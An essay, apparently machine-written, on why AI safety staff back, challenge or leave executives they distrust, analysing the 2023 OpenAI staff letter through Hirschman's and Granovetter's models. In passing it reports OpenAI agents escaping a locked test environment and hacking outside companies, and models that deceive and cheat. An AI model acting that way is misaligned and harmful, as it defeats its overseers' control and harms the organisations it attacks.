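# Lesser-evil reasoning among AI safety staff: whether to back, challenge or leave leaders they distrust

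## What lesser-evil reasoning means for safety staff at AI companies

Some safety staff at AI companies distrust their executives and sometimes have to decide whether to support the chief executive anyway. Colleagues may ask them to sign a letter, the company may want a public endorsement, or another employer may offer them a job. Some sign, endorse or stay because they expect the alternative to be worse. This is a lesser-evil argument, which holds that one should support or take part in something bad because refusing would lead to something worse. In the AI industry, the feared outcome is usually that a less careful competitor will gain the skilled staff and, with them, the technical lead.

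Jacob Coxon drew public attention to lesser-evil reasoning when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. He had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon described Anthropic's staff as people who understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this but stayed. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

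Hubinger and Marks were writing about the danger of the technology, not distrust of the people in charge. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is better evidence of distrust. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, and researchers and employees who knew what releasing the newest models would involve said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, so the report shows that the distrust exists, but not how many people share it.

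### The companies and their safety staff

Frontier AI companies build the most capable AI models. In September 2026, NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* put OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of the group, and Google DeepMind also belongs to it. Safety staff are the employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of their company's systems.

California's law SB 53 comes close to defining both "AI company" and "safety staff". Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the law applies to large developers that have trained or are training a "frontier model", with extra duties for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are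 protected when they report a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no law. Their colleagues are protected only when they report a violation of SB 53. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it ambiguous who counts as a covered employee in borderline cases.

AI companies employ few safety staff by any count. In the March column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) estimated that roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, work on safety. The estimate is rough, and Mentat's commentary on the column, *Safety's rounding error*, objects that it adds an xAI team of two or three to some 200 people at OpenAI without defining what counts as safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey that also covers organisations outside the companies, estimates that there are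 about 620 full-time technical safety researchers.

Some safety staff have bargaining power because their skills are scarce. A company cannot build better models without highly specialised researchers, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the best of them drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep such people. But elite machine learning researchers in general have this leverage, and safety specialists share in it to the extent that they could do the same work for a rival, or that more sought-after colleagues would quit if they did. It also has limits. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a signal of how much dissent the company would tolerate.

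### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the lesser-evil argument for backing a leader runs as follows.

1. The leader is bad: he or she cannot be relied on to handle dangerous AI systems with enough care.
2. The likely alternative is worse.
3. My backing makes the worse alternative less likely.
4. No third option open to me does better.

Therefore I should back the leader. "Backing" here means any act that strengthens the leader's position, from a public endorsement to another year of work. The argument depends on all four premises, and each can be false for a different reason.

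If the leader is not in fact bad, there is no dilemma, and the researcher can support the leader on the merits. Distrust often has to rest on partial information. OpenAI's board fired and then rehired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, after which it lost three safety-minded directors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that their loss "sealed the deal", but he also said he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. The companies can point to some restraint. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

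Whether the alternative is worse depends on who would gain the people and the lead if this leader fell. Staff at every company except the least careful one can truthfully say that some competitor is worse, but that competitor may not be the one that would gain. If the staff would scatter among several firms, or go to one that is about as careful, the claim that the alternative is worse fails. The gap also has to be large enough to matter. Coxon, who had seen both OpenAI and Anthropic from inside, thought that Anthropic's staff had absorbed the stakes and OpenAI's had not, but still concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. On that view, one company is better than the other but may still end in disaster.

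The claim about one's own backing is causal, and it can be wrong in two ways. The backing may achieve nothing, because the leader would have survived without it or because someone else would have done the same work. (A person's replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do so.) Or it may do harm, if a leader who feels secure takes more risks, or if a gifted researcher who stays helps to speed up the AI race. The claim can also be true of the staff as a group but close to false for each member. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow Altman to Microsoft. Together they helped to bring him back, but the letter would have had much the same force with any one name missing. Anyone who relies on the claim therefore needs an estimate of their own share of the effect.

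People tend to leave the last premise unspoken. The case for it starts from the structure of the race, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma, since all the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing whatever the others do. If nobody can change that structure, the only choice left is which company to help. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, tried to change it. Without having to back any company's leader, they signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

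Altman spoke in similar terms that month, after OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. He said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that the pace of development might have to be managed. But on August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A coordinated slowdown was thus a serious proposal in the second half of 2026, and staff could work for it, but none of them could bring it about alone.

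Other third options are more modest and easier to take. A researcher can stay but decline to sign, agree to sign only if the company changes something about how it is run, or take a concern to a regulator. These options are easy to overlook under a deadline. Someone with one evening to answer a letter will probably see two choices, and the premise that there are only two will seem more plausible than it is.

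### Endorsing, signing and staying

Discussions of lesser-evil reasoning often run together three acts that differ in what they commit a person to.

| Act | How public it is | How easily the person can reverse it | What it hands the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the leader | Fully public, under one name | With difficulty: a retraction is itself news and costs the endorser credibility | Trust from outsiders, especially if the endorser is a known sceptic |
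| Signing a letter | Usually public, but one name among many | Easily before delivery, hardly at all afterwards | Proof of numbers, to use against a board, a rival or a government |
| Continuing to work | Mostly private | On any day, though finished work stays with the company | Labour, know-how and an intact team |

A reason that justifies one of these acts may not justify the others. Suppose a researcher believes that if they left, a less careful person would take over the job of testing models for dangerous abilities. That is a reason to keep the job but not to praise the chief executive, because the testing continues with or without the praise. To justify an endorsement by lesser-evil reasoning, the researcher would have to believe that the leader's public standing prevents the worse outcome, which is a much more specific claim. Staff can stay without vouching for anyone. Marks, for example,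 kept working at Anthropic while stating publicly, in a personal capacity, that researchers have no reliable way to align the systems they build.

Letters are harder to classify because their effect depends on what they say. A letter that demands a leader's return strengthens that leader, while "Pacing the Frontier" strengthened a policy. The list of names also affects the people who read it. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter against government pressure to loosen limits on military AI. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies through fear that a rival would give in, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Signing shows colleagues where one stands, which can free them to act. But if people sign because their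 teammates are watching, each new name makes the support look broader than it is.

Continued work attracts the least attention of the three and probably contributes the most. It is also harder to undo than it looks, because a researcher who resigns cannot take back a training method already handed over, and the company can keep using it under any leadership.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for this kind of choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked what customers and members do when a firm or other organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it by objecting (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes a member delay leaving.

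Leaving a company without explanation ("exit") tells its leaders less than speaking up ("voice"). In Lowenstein's (2025) example, a restaurant owner learns more from a diner who complains that the hamburger is overcooked than from one who never comes back. When a researcher resigns quietly, executives have to guess why, and they may prefer to put it down to burnout or a better offer, not a safety failure. Lowenstein also notes that exit rules out using voice later, whereas someone who has spoken up can still leave. But AI staff who leave may still be heard outside the company. Coxon's warning reached a wide audience because he was leaving. Departing researchers do lose their voice inside the company, along with the current knowledge that makes criticism precise.

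Hirschman also held that voice draws much of its force from the possibility of exit. Managers listen more closely to a complaint from someone who might leave and whose departure would hurt, and members who know their departure would hurt have more reason to speak. If a researcher fully accepts the lesser-evil argument and says that every rival is worse, the chief executive can infer that the researcher will stay whatever happens. The researcher may keep objecting, but no longer with an implied threat to leave.

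Loyalty can therefore help or hinder reform. Hirschman valued it because the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and loyalty keeps them long enough to object. He had seen the Nigerian railways stay bad despite competition from trucks, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to the trucks. But where loyalty keeps people only by making it more painful to leave, leaders can retain them while conceding less to them.

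Later writers have questioned how much voice depends on being able to leave. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that people with few ways out have strong reason to organise, and that their protests show leaders what has gone wrong. On this account, leaders respond when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but respond less when leaving is possible but hard. Many AI safety staff could find another job quickly, but no job would take them out of reach of a dangerous AI system, which may be part of why so many have turned to joint letters. Hirschman came to think that he had been too timid about voice. In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that the effort voice takes can become a benefit, because people sometimes value taking part in collective action for its own sake.

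Hirschman argued that when an organisation's failures harm everyone, including former members, a member may believe that leaving would make it worse. As its conduct deteriorates, the stakes rise and the reason to stay and prevent the worst seems to grow stronger. He had in mind American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War and did not resign. The lesser-evil argument works the same way, and none of its four premises sets a point at which to stop. William Saunders, who used to work at OpenAI, draws a similar warning from the Manhattan Project in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He writes that there were plausible arguments both for joining the work and for later using the bomb, "ostensibly inviting a lesser horror" to prevent a greater one. He concludes that weighing consequences is a poor guide for people whose picture of the world may be wrong or whose surroundings may have biased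 their thinking, and he prefers principles that hold up across many situations. This gives staff a reason to check their premises with someone who has no stake in the answer, though it does not refute the lesser-evil argument, since a biased person's premises may still be true.

Staff who distrust their leaders have settled on three positions. Some stay and support the leadership because they think its fall would hand the lead to someone worse. Others leave to withdraw their labour and speak freely. A third group stays and dissents openly, accepting that they may lose their jobs. They disagree about where staff go when they leave and who replaces them, how much influence safety staff have from inside, how to tell a sound reason for staying from an excuse, and whether complicity (the philosophical term for taking part in a wrong that others lead) is wrong even when it reduces the harm.

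## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The directors' first duty was to OpenAI's mission of building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that is generally smarter than people) for the benefit of humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking the investors, and in November they did. Within five days the staff, the investors and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had brought him back. Some of the people who signed the staff's letter had privately called Altman dishonest, so the episode is the industry's best-known case for studying lesser-evil reasoning.

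### Five days

On Thursday, November 16, four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, names them as Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. They announced the decision on Friday, explaining only that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board.

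Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring both men back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch who had long argued for caution about AI. Soon afterwards Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman for a new AI unit and assured OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for all of them.

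The staff's letter followed on Monday, November 20. The signers said they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgment and care" for OpenAI's mission and employees. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and Brockman and all its current members resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed that day. Sources usually give the final count as 747, or 97 percent, though Field puts it above 750.

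Altman was chief executive again five days after the firing. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him resigned, Courthouse News reports, and D'Angelo stayed. In court in 2026, Nadella acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some candidates to replace them and approved others, according to California Insider.

Microsoft's offer gave the staff's threat to resign much of its force, because hundreds of people could move together to a rich company and keep the same boss. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. The directors' decision to give way thus also rested on lesser-evil reasoning. They had distrusted Altman enough to fire him, but the alternative to taking him back was an empty OpenAI, with Altman and the staff at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board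 would oversee them.

Toner's testimony also shows that the staff's position was circular. Many signers feared that OpenAI would fall apart without Altman, but that danger came largely from their own threat to leave, and each new signature made it worse. Some of the danger did exist before the letter, since Altman and Brockman had already gone and some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero. But any signer who saw the letter as only a response to an inevitable collapse overlooked how the signers were making collapse more likely.

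### What the directors distrusted

Most of the inside evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought over its conversion into a for-profit company. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports. The verdict therefore does not settle whether the witnesses were right about Altman. They testified under oath, but about two years or more after the events and in answer to questions that lawyers chose.

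The directors' complaint was mainly about Altman's honesty. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving his candour and resistance to board oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley told the court that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra). Toner also testified that the safety of ChatGPT was not the board's main worry (Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*).

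Dishonesty matters to safety because directors can't check whether the company is being careful if they can't believe the chief executive. Some of the alleged dishonesty was also about safety itself. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. McCauley described a similar false statement about the model GPT-4 Turbo.

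### Sutskever's vote and signature

Sutskever reversed his position sharply during the affair. In an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he had thought the appropriate action was "termination". He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

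Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". By Monday he had signed their letter, which demanded that the whole board resign, including him. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", he wrote on X, adding that he had never meant to harm the company.

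Sutskever does not seem to have signed because he had come to trust Altman. At the trial he said that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the deposition he conceded that much of the memo rested on what Murati had told him, and that he had not thought to check it with the other people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he had not learned any facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo incident.

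Sutskever's view of the alternative to Altman's return better explains his reversal. After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that at the time "the answer was definitely 'No' for me". His choice of Altman over the end of OpenAI therefore has the form of a lesser-evil argument.

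This argument differed from the one about a careless rival, however. Sutskever said he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to take on the staff. He also opposed a merger the directors discussed that weekend, in which Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff with a strong interest in safety, would take over OpenAI's leadership. A person thinking only about safety would have had to take that option seriously, and the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was. Asked why he objected, Sutskever said, "I just didn't want to." Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once, so the merger may never have been a real option. But his answer suggests that attachment to OpenAI, which Hirschman would call loyalty, influenced him alongside any estimate of risk.

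Money could have influenced him too. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth in 2023. By May 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These ties give him a reason to be kind to the company, so his harsh account of Altman is more believable, but his account of his own motives is harder to rely on.

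Near the end of the deposition, Sutskever said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be good at handling power, and that the choice will be "like choosing between different politicians". This view lowers the standard a leader has to meet, but it does not by itself favour Altman. If all the likely leaders are much the same, there is little reason to prevent one from replacing another.

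### Murati's part in both campaigns

Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo against Altman came from Murati. She said under oath that Altman was "not always" honest with her, undermined her in her job and set executives against one another. Her complaints went back at least to September 2022, when she wrote a document, apparently shared with Altman, about constant panic and shifting priorities. But she described her concerns as "completely management related", so they were less about the danger of AI than the safety version of the lesser-evil argument requires.

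Murati was then the first person to sign the letter for Altman's return. Field describes 78 text messages that the two exchanged over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. When Altman asked whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter, Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Early on Monday she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board seemed close to resigning, citing Sutskever's signature on "our petition" as evidence. The letter was therefore part of a negotiation involving Altman rather than a spontaneous poll of the staff.

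Murati has said more than once that she acted because OpenAI was at risk of collapse. She told the court that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly (ifeng, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026).

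A text message she sent during the crisis is better evidence, because she wrote it before she had to defend her choice. On Monday morning she asked Nadella to publicly support the team, since it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI. She was worried about losing researchers to rivals while she was helping to restore a leader she distrusted. But she did not say that DeepMind or xAI would be less careful, and any executive might send the same text for purely commercial reasons.

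Toner testified that Murati would continue as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the firing. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that Murati's own support would have done much to legitimise the decision. She also said Murati had no interest in telling her team how far her own complaints had contributed to it. If Toner is right, the staff judged the directors without an important piece of evidence, and Murati could have reduced the risk of collapse by supplying it. Murati says she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Both accounts may be true, since each side seems to have been waiting for the other to explain the decision to the staff.

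### A safety researcher's reason for signing

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 on a team that prepared for the arrival of AGI, signed the letter. According to Business Insider's report *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury in May 2026 that she signed only because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft. She believed Microsoft would be even less devoted to AI safety. She said Altman's return had seemed to her "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

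This is almost exactly the lesser-evil argument that safety staff usually make, with a named competitor, Microsoft, as the worse alternative. But it is one person's account, given two and a half years later, and the comparison with Microsoft comes from the reporter's paraphrase. The quoted words concern only the collapse of OpenAI. Campbell was a witness for Musk and one of 12 former employees behind a court filing in the same lawsuit (Goldman, 2025), so she had a reason to present her earlier signature for Altman as reluctant. However, she also testified that Musk's own company probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, which did not help Musk's case. Her account of why she signed is credible, but it doesn't show how many other safety staff shared her reason.

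She also testified that after Altman's return she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. But the letter she had signed called for the old directors to go. Those who signed it chose Altman over Microsoft and also helped to remove the people who had tried to hold him to account. Anyone who signed for the sake of safety needed to believe that keeping the staff out of Microsoft was worth losing those directors too.

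The threat was a gamble for someone with Campbell's fears. To keep the staff from moving to Microsoft, she joined them in threatening to move there. If the directors had refused to yield, the signers would have had to either carry out the threat, which would have brought about the result she feared, or go back on the letter, in which they said they would leave imminently unless the directors resigned. The gamble succeeded because the directors cared about keeping OpenAI together, although the signers had accused them of not caring about the mission and the employees.

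### Other reasons people signed

The signers expressed their anger at the board in the letter itself. They objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and wrote that it had put their work at risk. The firing had surprised them, and the directors had given the public little explanation beyond a phrase about candour. A person could be angry about this even with a low opinion of Altman.

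Loyalty to Altman is harder to establish. Hundreds of employees posted hearts or the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered several of them with hearts. Many no doubt meant it, but they posted in front of colleagues and managers, so it is hard to tell from the posts who felt affection for him and who wanted to be seen supporting him. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her account is secondhand, but if the calls happened, some staff formed their view of the firing from the two men it had removed.

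The financial incentive is well documented, but its effect on anyone's decision can only be inferred. Investors led by Thrive Capital were planning to buy employees' shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees had not yet been paid, and South China Morning Post reported that the sale could be in jeopardy if Altman did not return. Staff with shares to sell therefore stood to gain from signing, whatever they thought of Altman. People rarely volunteer such a motive, so the lack of admissions is weak evidence against it. The incentive also applied to safety staff who held shares. The money could have influenced a researcher who sincerely feared Microsoft without the researcher noticing, since both were reasons to sign.

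Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Patel podcast, he said that he had not signed the letter despite pressure from colleagues. He agreed that the directors should resign, but objected to details of the letter, particularly that it did not ensure the new board's independence. OpenAI fired him in 2024, and he said that before the dismissal the company had questioned him about his loyalty and his conduct during the board crisis.

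This is Aschenbrenner's side of a dispute, and one person's refusal doesn't show how much pressure others felt. But it does show that safety staff had a third option that Monday, which was to support part of the letter without signing on to the rest.

### How one signature leads to the next

The sociologist Mark Granovetter offered a way to think about such cascades in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted. A threshold reflects both what the person wants and what they risk by acting in a small group.

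Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the person with threshold 1, two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would sign, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two signatures.

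Let F(r) be the number of people whose threshold is r or lower. Once r people have signed, F(r) people are willing to sign, so signing stops when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, F(r) = r + 1 until everyone has joined, so signing continues until then. In the second crowd, F(1) = 1, so signing stops after one person. The outcomes differ this much even though the crowds' average thresholds differ by only 0.01. Granovetter concluded that an observer cannot infer from a crowd's size what its members want.

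Nobody measured the thresholds of OpenAI's staff, so we can't use the model to prove what happened there, but several known events would have made signing easier. Murati's name was at the top of the letter, so employees knew they would have a powerful executive on their side. Microsoft had promised them jobs, so they risked less if their threat failed. Sutskever's signature suggested that even the board was splitting. If Murati had instead publicly defended the firing on the first day, the letter might have collected far fewer names, even with employees' private opinions unchanged.

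### Why the reason weakens for late signers

Premise 3 of the lesser-evil argument is that one's own backing makes the worse alternative less likely. In Granovetter's first crowd, how far that is true depends on a person's place in the signing order. If the person with threshold 1 refuses to sign, the letter gets one signature instead of 100. If the person with threshold 50 refuses, it gets 50, and if the person with threshold 99 refuses, it gets 99. In general, a refusal by the person with threshold k reduces the total by 100 − k signatures.

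Late signatures also have less effect on the board. If the directors already could not run OpenAI without the 700 of its 770 employees who have signed, they learn little from one more name. As an invented example, if 700 signatures make the board 95 percent likely to yield, and the remaining 70 would together raise this to 96 percent, each late signature raises the likelihood by an average of about 1 in 7,000.

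Meanwhile, refusing becomes riskier as more people sign. A missing name attracts no attention when half the staff have not signed, but at 747 signatures only about 23 people are missing, and colleagues can identify them by comparing the letter with a staff list. If Altman returns, as looks increasingly likely, those people will be working for a chief executive they conspicuously declined to support. So signing does the least for safety when it does the most for the signer. A late signer may still sincerely believe that signing is the lesser evil, but self-protection would explain the signature at least as well.

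A defender of late signing could answer that the stakes are enormous, so one chance in 7,000 of preventing a disaster is worth a signature. This argument has some force, but it requires the signer to be confident about which outcome is the disaster. A signer might be 60 percent sure that Altman's return is better for safety, and think it would do as much harm if they are wrong as good if they are right. Subtracting the 40 percent chance of harm from the 60 percent chance of benefit leaves an expected benefit one-fifth as large as it would be if they were certain. The signer also has to subtract the harm of losing the old directors and of losing credibility as a critic.

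Some signatures mattered more than others. Sutskever was a director, and Murati treated his signature as a sign that the board was about to give way, so its effect hardly depended on the total. Safety staff might also have had unusual weight as a group. If most of them had refused together, the directors could have pointed out that the people hired to worry about AI's dangers were not asking for Altman back. That possibility gave each of them a reason to find out what the others thought before signing, which is difficult to do in a day. But that is an argument for coordinating, and it supports a joint signature as much as a joint refusal or a separate letter. How far any of this applies to Campbell depends on when she signed.

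The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not hold because of social pressure. Employees who privately wanted Altman gone but signed to protect their careers would be a clear case. Campbell was not, by her own account, because she did want him back, given what she expected to happen otherwise. But even signers with her reason may have had to endorse claims they didn't believe. The letter gave them no way to say that they distrusted Altman but feared Microsoft more, and it described directors who shared their distrust as incompetent.

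Someone reading the list cannot tell the two kinds of signature apart, or distinguish either from an enthusiast's. Kuran's main concern was that people then use the falsified opinions as evidence. A safety researcher who had doubts about Altman and saw 700 names could easily conclude that hardly anyone shared them, even though some of the 700 may have had similar doubts and drawn the same conclusion. A secret ballot with separate questions about Altman, the directors and the move to Microsoft would have shown how many people held each view. The board could see from the letter how many people it stood to lose, which was enough to bring Altman back, but the 97 percent figure does not measure trust in him.

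## The case for staying and supporting the leadership

Most safety staff back their leaders simply by going to work. Few ever have to decide overnight whether to sign a letter, so they have time to consider their reasons. Joe Carlsmith explained his publicly in November 2025, when he left the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. His new job was to help design the "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should behave.

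In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith says he thinks the technology his new employer is developing has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk. The only justifications he finds viable appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways instead".

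Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead who agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, also stayed at Anthropic. (Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people intend.) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan so far for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one. The quoted remarks do not include his reason for staying. The lack of a solution might lead a specialist to keep working on the problem, but it could also be a reason for the company to stop. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hubinger called Anthropic "very good" and reminded readers that he works there.

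Neither man seems to distrust his leaders as much as Ilya Sutskever distrusted Sam Altman. Carlsmith thinks it was bad that Anthropic used to have secret agreements forbidding former staff to criticise it, and he wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. But he feels better about its attitude to safety than about some competitors'. Four arguments support the two men's position, though a researcher who trusts the chief executive less than they do can use only some of them.

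### Working beside the strongest models

Some safety research requires early access to the most capable models. Carlsmith's examples include doing alignment research on these models and publishing the results, demonstrating their frightening behaviour, and handing much of the research to AI systems once they are good enough. His own task is an even clearer case, because only Anthropic decides what goes into Claude's constitution.

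Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to think that access to models matters more than it used to. He writes that studying the alignment risks of the models available in 2023 felt like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly.

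Access is valuable only if the work itself reduces risk, and Carlsmith raises a serious doubt about whether his does. On one view, most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, so better instructions would not help much. He gives this view some weight, but replies that an AI system could also cause a catastrophe by following its instructions, much as King Midas was harmed by getting what he asked for. He adds that the content of the instructions may affect how well training makes a model obey them. He also expects the constitution to matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

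This argument can hold even if the company is not a force for good. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably is one, but he says the question is "not a decisive crux". His starting assumption is that new employees strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so if the company does harm on balance, they probably will too. But some employees' work pushes in a better direction than the company as a whole, and he believes this of several safety researchers he knows, including some at companies he considers worse than Anthropic. A researcher who distrusts the chief executive can therefore use the argument, provided that managers let the work go ahead and act on the findings.

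The argument would be somewhat weaker if outsiders could get the same access. In his essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to hosting "embedded evaluators", who work for an outside organisation but see nearly as much as employees do. By November 2026 the company had begun working with some. A researcher who mainly finds and reports dangers might eventually do that as an evaluator, but someone who designs the training still has to be on the staff.

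### Who would take the job

The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urged AI researchers to quit. One commenter put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 percent but still advised them to stay. The commenter made the replaceability argument, that whoever replaced them would probably be almost as good at the work and "care far less than you do about AI existential risk". The commenter also thought it would be better to have worried people in place on the day when many staff try to persuade their bosses to pause.

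The commenter had in mind researchers who make models more capable. If such a researcher leaves and the company hires someone nearly as good, development hardly slows, so staying does little extra harm. By the same reasoning, safety staff would prevent very little harm by staying if the company could replace them with people who are equally able and determined.

Safety staff who use the argument therefore need to show that their replacement would do the safety work worse. The replacement might care less about safety, but people who apply for safety jobs probably tend to care about it. The newcomer is more likely to lack skill, knowledge of the company's systems, or the standing to give executives bad news. A researcher can estimate these gaps, for instance by asking who applied the last time a similar job was open.

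Replaceability applies to the good a researcher does as well as the harm, though it is easy to consider it only for the harm. A researcher might reason that the company would move just as fast without them, but that nobody else would do their safety work as well. Both claims can be true, since many people can speed up training and fewer may be able to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, but each claim needs its own evidence.

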